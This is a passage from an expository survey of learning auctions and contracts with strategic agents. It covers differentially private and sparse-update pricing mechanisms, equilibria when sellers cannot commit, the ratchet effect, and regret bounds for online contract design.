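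When $n$ bidders compete for $m$ copies of the item in each round, the seller must also hide each bid's effect on who wins, because rivals react to their own results. The theorem then requires $m$ to be at least of order $\sqrt{\tau n}/\alpha^3$. To keep the loss to 0.1 per copy while selling fewer copies than there are bidders, the seller needs at least about $10^6\tau$ bidders in every round.

### Learning a whole auction

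A single reserve price is best when the bidders are alike. If they come from $n$ groups with different values, the seller can earn more from Myerson's auction, which adjusts each bid for the distribution of values in the bidder's group before comparing bids. *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees* (Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) shows how to learn this auction from bidders who each take part in at most $k$ rounds and draw a new value each time.

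Their first mechanism keeps a private estimate of each group's bids and runs Myerson's auction as if the estimates were correct. If values are at most 1 and the other bidders are truthful, a bidder who takes part in $k$ rounds can gain at most about $2\eta k$ by lying. For a fixed number of groups, regret is of order $\sqrt T+1/\eta$, ignoring logarithms and rounding, so setting $\eta=1/\sqrt T$ gives regret of order $\sqrt T$. With a million rounds, a bidder who takes part in 100 of them could then gain at most about 0.2.

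A NeurIPS reviewer objected that this is a weak guarantee, because privacy limits what a bidder gains from telling the truth as well as from lying, and obvious small improvements may remain. The second mechanism therefore runs, with some probability, an auction in which every lie loses money. It also makes winners and payments private, so that a bidder cannot use them to influence his rivals. In equilibrium, bids are then close to the true values. However, Abernethy and colleagues have to assume, rather than derive from the mechanism, that the distribution of equilibrium bids changes little from round to round.

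They describe the second mechanism's remaining revenue loss as a small constant, but their detailed bound does not support this. With values of at most 1 and $J$ items per round, the bound includes a loss of $J\ln n/\eta$ per round, where $n$ is the number of bidders. The incentive argument requires $\eta$ below about 1, so with three or more bidders this term exceeds $J$, the most the seller could earn in a round. *Differentially Private Mechanism Design via Quantile Estimation* later addressed the same task with a method that achieves privacy with $\delta = 0$ and takes little extra computing time.

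### A weaker form of privacy is enough

Huang et al. and Abernethy et al. make the seller's whole sequence of records private. In *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, Huh and Kandasamy (2024) require only that each round's choice be private on its own. Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, has this property without added noise because it chooses each option with a probability that grows exponentially with that option's past earnings, like the random choice between two prices above.

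Adding up the small leaks over $T$ rounds would give a useless bound, so they reason backwards from the end. In the last round, a bidder has no future to influence. In the round before, he knows that everyone will be truthful afterwards, so his bid can affect only the seller's next choice, and so on back to the start. In every round the seller also runs, with a small probability, a mechanism that punishes any lie. If every lie loses at least β there, regret is of order

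$$\left(\log|\Pi|+\frac1\beta\right)\sqrt{LT},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of mechanisms she chooses among. $L$ is at most the number of rounds in which a bidder takes part, and at most his effective horizon if he discounts at a constant rate. The method also covers problems without payments, such as where to place a mobile clinic. It needs values on a discrete list, since β shrinks to zero as possible values get closer together. They also prove that, against a single buyer who returns every round, no truthful mechanism built from posted prices can guarantee regret below $L/4$.

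### The Sparse Update Mechanism

In 2025, Huh and Kandasamy used a secret coin toss instead of privacy. Their Sparse Update Mechanism prices items with different features for several buyers, who take turns, one per round. The seller uses affine pricing rules, which set the price to a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, or to zero if the result is negative. Each round has three steps.

1. Before she sees the item's features, the seller secretly picks a pricing rule. With probability ε she picks a random constant price, and otherwise she uses the rule that her learning algorithm recommends.
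2. The buyer sees the features and submits a sealed bid. He buys at her price if his bid is at least as high.
3. She tosses a secret coin. With probability ρ she passes the bid to the learning algorithm, and otherwise she never uses it.

Any no-regret algorithm for choosing among a finite list of rules will do, including Hedge. The seller must know a cap $\bar\gamma<1$ on the buyers' discount factors, and she sets

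$$\rho=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{(1-\bar\gamma)\,\varepsilon^3}{2048\,\bar\gamma}\right\}.$$

Suppose $\bar\gamma=0.9$, ε = 0.1, and a buyer with value 0.8 bids 0.5. The seller sets a random price in one round in ten. That price falls between 0.5 and 0.8 three times in ten, and the buyer then misses a surplus of 0.15 on average. Underbidding therefore loses him 0.0045 on average. It can help him later only if the seller uses his bid, which happens once in 18 million rounds. His bid can then change his later surplus by at most $2\bar\gamma/(1-\bar\gamma)=18$, so he gains at most about 0.000001 on average.

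The proof uses this comparison to show that in every Nash equilibrium, all bids lie within ε/4 of the true values. In such an equilibrium, no buyer can gain by changing only his own plan. Suppose that a buyer's plan sometimes calls for a bid farther than ε/4 from his value. He could bid truthfully on those occasions and afterwards follow the old plan as if he had made the false bid and received its outcome. If the seller discards the bid, his later surplus is unchanged, because her prices are the same and the other buyers never saw the bid. If she uses it, he loses at most $2\bar\gamma/(1-\bar\gamma)$. The random prices make the switch profitable on balance, so the old plan was not part of an equilibrium. The seller rounds bids to a fine grid, which makes the game finite and ensures that an equilibrium exists.

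With Hedge, strategic regret is of order

$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon+\frac1{\varepsilon^{5/2}}\sqrt{\frac{\bar\gamma}{1-\bar\gamma}}\right)\sqrt{T\log\frac T\varepsilon}\;+\;\varepsilon T .$$

The discount cap $\bar\gamma$ enters through $\bar\gamma/(1-\bar\gamma)$, the effective horizon at the cap, excluding the current round. Raising the cap from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this horizon from 9 to 99, so the seller must use one eleventh as many bids, and the corresponding part of the bound grows about 3.3 times. Setting the cap too low does limited damage. With ε = 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, a true discount factor of 0.99 raises the limit on lies in the proof from about 0.009 to 0.03.

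The mechanism is simple but learns very slowly. With a cap of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it takes about nine billion rounds to collect 500 usable bids, partly because the constant 2048 is conservative. Using 100 times as many bids would raise the limit on lies only tenfold, to about 0.09. Secret sampling also seems to cause more regret than private totals do. For a seller who chooses from a simple list of prices and ignores features, the same calculation gives regret of order $T^{4/5}$, compared with $T^{3/4}$ for Huang and colleagues.

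### Every equilibrium, not just one

With a single buyer, a regret bound describes what happens when he follows a best plan. When several buyers return, each one's best plan depends on what the others do, and there may be many equilibria with different revenues. A proof that truthful bidding is an equilibrium does not show that buyers will choose it.

For example, if a seller sets each bidder's reserve from his rivals' bids, two patient bidders could keep both reserves low by bidding low, with each planning to bid high forever if his own reserve ever rises. Each may then do best to keep bidding low, even though truthful bidding is also an equilibrium. This arrangement cannot last under the Sparse Update Mechanism, because a buyer who goes back to bidding truthfully gains immediately and the others almost certainly never find out.

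Huh and Kandasamy therefore measure regret at the equilibrium that is worst for the seller. They say it is unclear whether earlier methods have guarantees for that equilibrium. When each round has a single bidder, Huang and colleagues' argument seems to provide such a guarantee, because it holds whatever the other bidders plan to do.

| Mechanism | What a buyer may see of others' past bids | Behaviour covered | Order of regret |
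|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, one bidder per round | Nothing | Near-truthful bids in equilibrium | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Abernethy and colleagues, first mechanism | Only his own results | Truthful bidding, an approximate equilibrium | $\sqrt T$ |
| Huh and Kandasamy (2024) | Everything | Truthful bidding, one exact equilibrium | $\sqrt T$ |
| Sparse Update Mechanism | Prices and pricing rules, but no bids | Every Nash equilibrium | $\sqrt T+\varepsilon T$ |

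The table treats ε and the buyers' patience as constants and omits logarithmic factors. The 2024 mechanism lets buyers see all past bids, but its proof assumes that the other buyers bid truthfully whatever they have seen. The Sparse Update Mechanism's guarantee holds in every equilibrium, but only because bids stay secret.

### Why the bound contains εT

For a fixed ε, the εT term means that the average loss per round need not go to zero as the game gets longer. Random prices, approximate pricing rules and small lies together can cost the seller up to 2ε per round. When ε = 0.1, this loss can reach 0.2 per round, whereas the best fixed price earns 0.25 per round if values are uniform between 0 and 1.

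The obstacle to removing this term is computing time. Huh and Kandasamy's algorithm for truthful buyers has the term too, so strategic buyers are not the cause. They prove that no fast algorithm that prices by affine rules can guarantee regret of order $T^z$ times a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the data, for any fixed $z<1$. This holds even if buyers are truthful and items are independent draws from one distribution. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

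Huh and Kandasamy start from the known hard problem of separating points with two different labels by a flat boundary. It is NP-hard to distinguish data in which some boundary classifies at least 7/8 of the points correctly from data in which none classifies more than 5/8 correctly. They turn each point into an item. For items with one label, prices above 1/2 earn slightly more than prices below it, and for items with the other label, prices below 1/2 earn slightly more. An affine rule that earns close to the maximum must therefore set high prices for most items with the first label and low prices for most items with the second, which separates most of the points.

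With about 100 features, the better price earns less than 0.0001 more per round than the worse one, so a seller who accepts a loss of 0.01 per round can ignore the difference. The theorem also leaves open whether a fast algorithm could match the best affine rule by using more complicated pricing rules.

For a fixed ε, the Sparse Update Mechanism runs in time polynomial in $T$ and the number of features, but the exponent grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ because the mechanism lists every rule that can be built from up to $256/\varepsilon^2$ past items. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 25,600 items, and over a million rounds the number of such rules has more than 100,000 digits, so nobody could run the algorithm as written. A seller with two or three features could replace the list with a grid of weights and keep the coin toss and random prices. With unlimited computing time, she could let ε shrink as the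 game gets longer, and the bound would then give regret of order $T^{6/7}$ for a fixed discount cap.

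## Sellers who cannot commit to a pricing rule

A pricing rule deters lies only if the seller keeps to it when she would rather not. Under Drutsa's PRRFES, she sells for long stretches at the last accepted price without acting on the buyer's answers. Under Zuo's menus, she permanently turns away a buyer who is still willing to pay. Without commitment, she would act on the answers and keep selling to the buyer she was supposed to turn away, and a buyer who expected this would answer differently. Even with commitment she loses an amount proportional to the buyer's effective horizon, as Amin and colleagues proved, and without it she can lose far more.

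Economists have studied this seller since the 1980s. She usually knows the distribution from which the buyer's value comes, but not the value itself, which stays the same in every round. In each round she posts whatever price is best for her from then on. The standard prediction for such a game is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a strategy for each side, covering every possible history of prices and answers, and a belief for the seller about the buyer's value after each history. Two conditions must hold:

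1. The seller updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the buyer follows his strategy. If he does something his strategy never calls for, the rule gives no answer and she may believe anything.
2. After every history, each side's strategy for the rest of the game is a best response to the other's, given the seller's belief.

The second condition rules out empty threats and promises, because each side must want to carry out its plan when the time comes.

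### Two rounds with uniform values

Suppose the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, there are two rounds, and nobody discounts. A seller who can commit charges 0.5 in both rounds and earns 0.5 in total on average. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, explain why a seller who cannot commit is unable to do the same. If the buyer refuses 0.5 in the first round, she concludes that his value is below 0.5 and charges 0.25 in the second. But a buyer with a value just above 0.5 gains almost nothing by buying twice at 0.5, and about 0.25 by waiting. He therefore also refuses, so a refusal does not show that the buyer's value is below 0.5.

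To find the equilibrium, let the first price be $p$ and suppose that buyers with values above a cutoff $t$ accept it. After a purchase, the seller knows that the value is at least $t$, and if $t$ is at least 1/2 she charges $t$. After a refusal, she believes that the value is uniform between 0 and $t$ and charges $t/2$. A buyer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent. If he accepts, he gains $t-p$ now and nothing later. If he refuses, he gains $t-t/2$ in the second round. So $t=2p$, and the seller expects to earn

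$$p(1-2p)+2p(1-2p)+p^2=3p-5p^2 .$$

The best first price is therefore 0.3, and buyers with values above 0.6 accept it. The second price is 0.6 after a purchase and 0.3 after a refusal. The seller earns 0.12 in the first round and 0.33 in the second, or 0.45 in total, which is 10 per cent less than with commitment. The buyer's expected surplus rises from 0.25 to 0.325, a larger gain than the seller's loss.

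Buyers with values between 0.3 and 0.6 refuse a first price below their value. In this example they are indifferent, because they would buy once at 0.3 either way. With discounting they strictly prefer to refuse. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005) solves the same game when both sides discount the second round by γ. At γ = 0.9 the first price is 0.326, and a buyer who refuses it is offered 0.296 in the next round. For any common discount factor, the seller earns less than she would by committing to a price of 0.5.

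### What commitment is worth

In 1984 David Baron and David Besanko found that when an agent's type never changes, the best long-term contract under full commitment repeats the best one-period contract. For a seller, that means charging the best single-sale price in every round and promising not to use what she learns from the first purchase.

Devanur and colleagues prove a general version by turning the repeated game into a one-shot sale, as Amin and colleagues did for their lower bound. They show that in any equilibrium, the average revenue per round cannot exceed that of the best one-shot sale. The argument covers several buyers, a random number of rounds, and objectives other than revenue. It requires a fixed value and equal discounting by buyer and seller. As the examples of advance payment and the impatient buyer showed, a seller can beat the best fixed price when either condition fails.

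A seller who cannot commit therefore never gains from being able to adjust her prices to a forward-looking buyer of this kind, and usually loses. She would do better if she could not recognise him, since Fudenberg and Villas-Boas point out that a seller who cannot tell returning customers from new ones charges the best fixed price each time and earns the full 0.5.

### The ratchet effect in regulation and employment

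A salesman who beats his quota this year may get a higher one next year, which gives him a reason to sell less. Economists call this the ratchet effect and have tested it in the laboratory. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies it in central planning. The planner revises a firm's incentive scheme based on its past output and cannot commit to how she will revise it, so the firm underproduces to avoid a more demanding scheme later.

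*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) adds hidden effort. In the first of two periods, a principal, such as a regulator, observes a firm's cost or profit, which depends on the firm's ability and on effort she cannot see. She then offers a new contract, and the firm may quit. The paper proves that no first-period contract leads firms to produce different results at every level of ability, so the principal cannot always infer a firm's ability from its performance. There is "much pooling", meaning that firms of differing ability deliver the same result.

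The difficulty is that a more able firm and a less able one may each be tempted to imitate the other. Suppose a firm can lower its cost by $e$ through effort with a disutility of $e^2/2$, and the regulator reimburses the cost and adds a fee. A regulator who knew the firm's ability would ask for one unit of effort and pay a fee of 1/2, leaving the firm no surplus. Now take two firms whose costs without effort differ by a small amount Δ. If the better firm passes for the worse one in the first year, it needs less effort to meet its second-year target and gains $\Delta-\Delta^2/2$. The first-year contract must pay it at least that much extra to reveal its ability. But the worse firm can then work harder for a year, collect the extra pay and quit.

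If both years count equally, adding the two conditions shows that the contract can separate the firms only if their first-year cost targets are at least $1-\Delta/2$ apart. Even for nearly identical firms, that is almost a full unit. A regulator who faces every level of ability within some range cannot set targets that far apart for every level, so many firms must end up meeting the same target.

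### Long games and collapsing prices

Without commitment, the seller loses 10 per cent over two rounds and can lose nearly everything in longer games. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole studied a buyer with one of two possible values in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), and Klaus Schmidt allowed any finite number of possible values in *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game* (1993). By Devanur and colleagues' summary, the seller in every equilibrium sets the price at the buyer's lowest possible value in all but the last few rounds.

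Suppose the buyer's value is 1 or 3 with equal probability and nobody discounts. A seller who commits to a price of 3 earns an average of 1.5 per round. Without commitment, she charges 1 in every round except the last, when she charges 3. Raising the price earlier would not increase her profit. With at least three rounds left, a buyer with value 3 who accepts a price above 1 reveals his value. He gains less than 2 now and nothing afterwards, because she charges him 3 in every later round. If he refuses, he can buy at 1 in the next round and gain 2. Over a million rounds, the seller earns about 1 million instead of 1.5 million.

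Schmidt's own game reverses the roles, so the seller has private information about his costs. The seller can credibly refuse any price below his highest possible cost until very near the end if his discount factor is above 0.5, because the surplus from later rounds then outweighs the surplus from the current one.

The seller's loss from the collapse depends on the buyer's lowest possible value. If values are uniform between 0.5 and 1, the best fixed price is already 0.5, and the seller loses nothing. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, Devanur and colleagues put her total revenue at a constant, however long the game, whereas commitment would earn her a quarter per round. Hart, Tirole and Schmidt proved their theorems for finite lists of values. For continuous values, Devanur and colleagues show that a game of more than two rounds has no equilibrium in which neither side randomises and the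 buyer follows a simple cutoff. A buyer at the cutoff $t$ who accepts a price $p$ gains $t-p$ and nothing afterwards. If he refuses, he becomes the highest-value buyer the seller still considers possible, and can buy in each of the next two rounds, first for at most $p$ and then for less than $t$. He therefore gains more by refusing, but a buyer at the cutoff would have to be indifferent, so no cutoff works.

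### A promise not to raise the price

Some sellers can promise not to raise a price while remaining free to lower it. Devanur and colleagues give the example of one- and two-year contracts for telephone or Internet service. In their model, the seller cannot charge more than a price the buyer has already accepted.

With values uniform on [0, 1] and two rounds, a promise not to raise the price after a purchase does not increase the seller's revenue. She charges 0.45 first, buyers with values above 0.6 accept and pay it twice, and the others are offered 0.3 in the second round, so she earns 0.45, the same as without the promise. In longer games the promise helps, but revenue grows only like $\sqrt{n/2}$ over $n$ rounds. She earns about 1.5 over ten rounds, compared with 2.5 under commitment, and about 700 over a million, compared with 250,000. In the million-round game the first price is about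 0.0014, yet buyers with values below 0.9993 refuse it because the promise still lets her lower the price after a refusal.

In 1972 Ronald Coase considered a monopolist who sells a durable good to buyers who can wait for a lower price. He conjectured that if she can change her price quickly enough, it falls to her cost at once. Hart and Tirole found that when a buyer and seller can sign a long-term contract but cannot promise never to renegotiate it, the outcome resembles the sale of a durable good without commitment. According to Liang's lecture notes on their paper, the seller earns the most with commitment or by renting to anonymous buyers, less by selling the good outright, and the least by renting it period by period to a buyer she recognises.

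### When nobody knows which round is the last

The argument for the collapse in long games works backwards from a known final round. Devanur and colleagues consider it more realistic for the game to have a fixed probability of stopping after each round, which has the same effect as a common discount factor γ. Many more outcomes are then possible.

If the seller promises not to raise her price, the repeated sale is equivalent to bargaining over a single item, with all payoffs multiplied by $T_\gamma$. One equilibrium fits Coase's conjecture. The seller always charges the same fraction of the highest value she still considers possible, the buyer's cutoff is a fixed multiple of the price, and the seller earns about $\sqrt{T_\gamma}/2$. At γ = 0.99 this is roughly 4.5, compared with 25 from committing to a price of 0.5. But Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere proved that a sufficiently patient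 seller can earn almost anything between zero and the full commitment revenue. In their construction, the price starts at 0.5 and falls extremely slowly, so a buyer with a higher value gains little by waiting. The seller doesn't cut the price faster because the buyer would then expect it to collapse as in the first equilibrium, and would wait for that.

Without any promise from the seller, an equilibrium that is even worse for her exists when γ is at least 1/2. She charges the lowest possible value in every round, every buyer accepts, and she learns nothing. If the lowest value is zero, she gives the item away in every round. If she tries a higher price, every buyer refuses, because accepting would convince her that the buyer has the highest possible value, and she would charge that value from then on. Any buyer would rather get the item free in every later round than buy it once today.

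Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Repeated Sales with Multiple Strategic Buyers*, show that almost any revenue is possible in this game too, but that only the zero-revenue equilibrium survives a set of natural refinements. Refinements are extra conditions that economists impose to choose among equilibria. Here there are three:

- The buyer follows a cutoff.
- Strategies depend on the past only through the seller's current belief.
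- The seller never charges a price outside the range of values that she thinks the buyer may have.

### Competing buyers

The zero-revenue result depends on the buyer having no rivals. When several buyers compete for one item each round, a buyer who refuses a price may lose the item to another. Immorlica and colleagues construct an equilibrium, consistent with their refinements, in which the seller starts with low prices and raises them gradually, as in an ascending auction spread over many rounds. Buyers drop out as the price passes what they will pay, and the seller then sells to those who remain. Her revenue per round is a constant fraction of what the best one-shot auction would earn.

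Rivalry for the item only partly explains this, because the seller can also earn a constant fraction when she has a copy for every buyer but must charge them all the same price. One buyer's purchase then has less effect on what he pays later, so buyers are more willing to reveal their values. If she can set a separate price for each buyer, they lose this protection, and she earns next to nothing in any equilibrium of a sufficiently natural form. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's reserves, which depend only on rivals' bids, protect bidders in a similar way, but in their model the seller commits to the pricing rule.

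### Mixing myopic and forward-looking buyers

Real customers differ in how far they plan ahead. Patel and colleagues study a seller who cannot commit to a pricing rule and who faces a mix of myopic and forward-looking buyers she cannot tell apart. In their two-round model, buyers' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and nobody discounts the future. The following figures come from their formulas.

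| Share of forward-looking buyers | First price | Lowest value at which they accept it | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.571 | – | 0.571 |
| 50% | 0.588 | 0.824 | 0.471 |
| Just below 63% | 0.558 | 0.834 | 0.436 |
| Just above 63% | 0.267 | 0.604 | 0.436 |
| 90% | 0.293 | 0.601 | 0.447 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.450 |

When fewer than about 63 per cent of buyers are forward-looking, the seller aims her prices at the myopic ones, starting high and cutting the price after a refusal. At about 63 per cent, the first price drops by more than half, and she switches to starting low and raising the price after a purchase. Adjusting prices earns her more than committing to a price of 0.5 only when fewer than about 37 per cent of buyers are forward-looking.

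Above the switch, replacing forward-looking buyers with myopic ones lowers revenue. Each myopic buyer is more profitable, but their presence makes a refusal stronger evidence of a low value. The seller's best reply to a refusal now includes a lower price, which makes refusing more attractive. To keep buyers with values above 0.6 accepting when 63 per cent of buyers plan ahead, she must lower her first price from 0.3 to about 0.266. She loses more from this price cut than she gains from the myopic buyers. The effect is small, at most 0.014 out of 0.45 in this example, but Patel and colleagues prove that it occurs for every distribution with a strictly concave revenue curve when nearly all buyers plan ahead. If the seller can commit, additional forward-looking buyers only lower her revenue.

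In a game without a known end, myopic buyers have the opposite effect, because they rule out the equilibrium in which the seller gives the item away. However few they are, she could earn something from them by charging a positive price. Patel and colleagues give an example in which the value is 1, 10 or 20 with equal probability, γ is 2/3 and almost all buyers plan ahead. The seller first charges 2. Forward-looking buyers who value the item at 20 accept and then pay 10 forever, while the others refuse and then pay 1 forever. A buyer with value 20 gains 38 whether he accepts or refuses. The seller earns 8.67 in discounted revenue, compared with 3 if she always charged the lowest value and 20 with commitment.

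They also prove a general guarantee under two conditions. The seller's prices must stay within the range of values that a myopic buyer could still have, and from any point on she must earn at least as much as she would by charging the bottom of that range forever. If values are continuous, start at zero and satisfy a standard regularity condition, she then earns at least a share $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ of what she could earn from the forward-looking buyers if she could commit, however few buyers are myopic.

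This share shrinks quickly as buyers become more patient, from 22 per cent at γ = 2/3 to 1 per cent at γ = 0.99. With uniform values, the guaranteed total is $\gamma/4$, which is less than the revenue from a one-round sale, even if the relationship lasts for thousands of rounds. When buyers are patient, the seller could get a firmer guarantee by ignoring those who plan ahead and learning the values of the rest. If one buyer in ten is myopic and the seller is very patient, this earns her about 0.05 per round, a fifth of what a committed price of 0.5 would earn.

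### How much depends on the equilibrium selected

When the last round is known and the possible values form a finite list, prices collapse in every equilibrium. When the end is uncertain, the zero-revenue prediction depends on the refinements, as Patel and colleagues' equilibrium with values of 1, 10 and 20 shows. It remains an equilibrium when there are no myopic buyers, and it satisfies the first two of Immorlica and colleagues' refinements. It fails only the third, because after a purchase at 2 the seller knows that the buyer's value is 20 but charges him 10, a price outside the range of values that she considers possible. She charges 10 because he would refuse anything higher.

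The two results do not strictly contradict each other, since Immorlica and colleagues proved theirs only for continuous values. But the third refinement is doubtful. It relies on a principle from one-shot sales, that charging less than the buyer's known value is pointless, and it selects an equilibrium that would fail if even one buyer in a million were myopic. Patel and colleagues suggest replacing it with a requirement that equilibria survive as the share of myopic buyers falls to zero, but they leave the details to later work.

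The range of outcomes also depends on what the seller may offer. Li (2025), in *Coasian Dynamics with Set-Valued Allocative Efficiency*, studies a broker who repeatedly negotiates the sale of consumer data to a producer with privately known costs. If the broker can offer only one data set at one price at a time and both parties are patient enough, his payoff can range from that of an immediate sale at a low price up to the commitment payoff. If he can offer a rich menu of data sets and prices, the equilibrium outcome is unique and immediately gives him the commitment payoff. Li attributes the multiple outcomes under single offers to a special feature of data. Several data sets can be equally efficient for the same producer, because an extra record costs the broker nothing to supply and the producer can ignore records he does not need.

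## Learning a contract from outcomes

A principal who pays by results sees only outcomes, so she learns slowly even from a myopic agent, who does not try to mislead her. Her regret against a myopic agent is the baseline for measuring the extra regret caused by an agent who holds back effort to raise his future pay.

In the standard learning model, the principal knows what each outcome is worth to her, but not the agent's possible actions, their costs or how likely each action is to produce each outcome. The agent may be the same person every time or a newcomer from a fixed population. Regret is how far her profit falls short of what the best single contract of the permitted kind would earn. In the theorems, rewards and payments are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

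### Why a small change in pay can make profit jump

In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 7, an agent with a share $\beta$ expects $4\beta-1$ from moderate effort and $6\beta-2$ from high effort. He therefore does nothing below a share of 1/4, makes a moderate effort between 1/4 and 1/2, and a high effort from 1/2 upwards. The principal earns 3 at a share of 1/4, but nothing at 0.24. As the share rises from 1/4, her profit falls steadily towards 2, then jumps back to 3 at 1/2.

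Overpaying is safe with a linear contract, because a larger share never makes the agent produce less on average, but it can be as bad as underpaying when each outcome has its own payment. In one example, the best contract pays 3 for a reward of 7 and nothing otherwise, and it earns the principal 3.5. If she pays 2.99 instead, the agent drops to moderate effort and she earns about 2.5. The same happens if she keeps the 3 and adds a payment of 0.01 for a reward of 1, because that outcome is more likely under moderate effort.

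Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, found that the principal can always safely move every payment a small fraction $s$ of the way towards the reward for that outcome. This gives the agent a share $s$ of her profit on top of the old contract, so he will switch only to an action that would have earned her at least as much under the old payments. Her profit therefore falls by at most the fraction $s$. In the example, $s=0.01$ changes the payments to 0, 0.01 and 3.04. The agent still makes a high effort, and she earns 3.465, exactly 1 per cent less.

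The same adjustment limits the principal's loss when the agent's choices are slightly suboptimal. If he gives up at most δ per round, an adjustment of $s$ limits her loss to $\delta/s+s$, which is $2\sqrt\delta$ at the best $s$, or 0.02 for δ = 0.0001. A leader in a general Stackelberg game has no such adjustment, as the defender's problem with a nearly indifferent attacker showed. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) uses the adjustment to prove that regret against such an agent grows at about the same rate as in Zhu and colleagues' general bound.

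### Learning a share is like learning a price

Zuo's equivalence between shares and prices covers tasks that either succeed or fail. In this setting, one agent can resemble a population of buyers. As the principal's cut grows, the agent switches from one action to the next and his success rate falls in steps, just as sales fall when a rising price exceeds one buyer's value after another. A single agent with many actions is therefore much harder to learn about than a single buyer with a fixed value.

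Because overpaying is safe, a fine grid of evenly spaced shares contains one that earns almost as much as the best share. Running a bandit algorithm on this grid gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, as with a grid of prices. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of $2T^{2/3}\log^{1/3}T$ for any number of outcomes. For a million rounds, their principal tries about 42 shares, and the regret bound is about 48,000.

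No algorithm can improve on the order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. Suppose every share earns the same, except that one interval of width 0.01 earns 0.01 more. This interval could be in any of 100 places, and the principal needs about 10,000 rounds in each place to detect a difference of 0.01 in noisy outcomes. The search would take all million rounds, at a loss of about 0.01 in each round. Zhu and colleagues build such a case with a single type of agent, who has about as many actions as there are places to search.

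Zuo calls that construction somewhat contrived. If profit has a single, smoothly rounded peak, the pricing results carry over and regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. Regret is also lower when the agent has few actions. *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* shows that with $n$ actions and $d$ types of agent, regret is of order $\sqrt{ndT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, when $n$ is below $T^{1/3}$. With three actions and one type, this is about 1,700 over a million rounds, compared with 10,000 at the general rate. The two rates are equal when there is one type with $T^{1/3}$ actions.

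The principal's limited view of the agent also slows her learning. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) assumes that she sees each agent's type after she posts the contract. Regret is then of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ for linear contracts, even without a smooth peak, and $\sqrt{mT\log T}$ for contracts with a separate payment for each of $m$ outcomes.

### A separate payment for each outcome

For these general contracts, Zhu and colleagues run a bandit algorithm on a finite set of contracts, chosen so that from every possible contract, some member of the set lies in nearly the safe direction. The set must be very large, and regret is of order $\sqrt m\,T^{1-1/(2m+1)}$. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024) points out that this bound exceeds $T$ unless $T$ is exponential in $m$.

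Zhu and colleagues also give a lower bound, which is of order $T^{m/(m+1)}$ when $m$ counts every outcome, including the one worth nothing. They state it as $T^{1-1/(m+2)}$, and their main text says $m$ includes the worthless outcome, but Ai and colleagues found that the proof leaves that outcome out. If $m$ did include it, the stated bound for a task that succeeds or fails would be $T^{3/4}$. That cannot be right, because the principal has no reason to pay for failure, so the best contract is linear and a grid of shares achieves $T^{2/3}$.

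Ai and colleagues also found a gap in Zhu and colleagues' proof of the lower bound for three or more outcomes. That proof makes one action slightly cheaper and works out which contracts lead the agent to choose it. It checks the agent's loss on each payment separately, but these losses add up, while he gets the discount only once. Ai and colleagues give a new proof of the lower bound and an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors, so $T^{m/(m+1)}$ is the best possible order for any fixed $m$. The 2026 survey by Dütting and colleagues still gives the lower bound as Zhu and colleagues stated it.

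The table counts all outcomes. The last two columns show how many rounds it takes to bring the average loss down to 0.01, ignoring constants, logarithms and factors that depend only on $m$.

| Outcomes | Exponent of $T$, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm | Exponent of $T$, best possible | Rounds, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm | Rounds, best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4/5 | 2/3 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{6}$ |
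| 3 | 6/7 | 3/4 | $10^{14}$ | $10^{8}$ |
| 5 | 10/11 | 5/6 | $10^{22}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 20/21 | 10/11 | $10^{42}$ | $10^{22}$ |

A principal who grades work more finely can write better contracts, but each extra grade multiplies the number of rounds she needs by 100 at this level of accuracy.

### Payment differences and the monotone response

Ai and colleagues first remove one dimension. If the principal adds 0.1 to every payment, the agent ranks his actions as before and she is 0.1 worse off. Only the $m-1$ differences between payments affect his choice, so she can set the lowest payment to zero. An indifferent agent might break the tie differently after such a change, but a small adjustment to the payments in the safe direction deals with this.

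Their second step uses the fact that the agent's response, although it may jump, always moves in the same direction as pay. Let $x$ be the vector of payment differences and $Q(x)$ the resulting probabilities of the outcomes, leaving out the one against which she measures the differences. The agent prefers his choice under $x$ to his choice under $y$ when the contract is $x$, and the reverse when it is $y$. Adding the two conditions gives

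$$(Q(x)-Q(y))\cdot(x-y)\;\ge\;0 .$$

For a task that succeeds or fails, this means that a larger bonus never lowers the success rate.

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 if he makes no effort, and with probability 0.6 if he makes an effort that costs him 0.2. He starts to make the effort at a bonus of 0.5, where the principal's profit jumps from 0.1 to 0.3. Bonuses of 0.499 and 0.5 are almost equal but earn very different profits. Ai and colleagues therefore label each contract by $z=x+Q(x)$, the bonus plus the success rate. The two contracts then have labels of about 0.7 and 1.1, so they are no longer close. In general,

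$$\|z(x)-z(y)\|^2\;\ge\;\|x-y\|^2+\|Q(x)-Q(y)\|^2 ,$$

because the inequality above makes the remaining term non-negative. Contracts with similar labels therefore have similar payments and similar outcomes, and so they earn similar profits.

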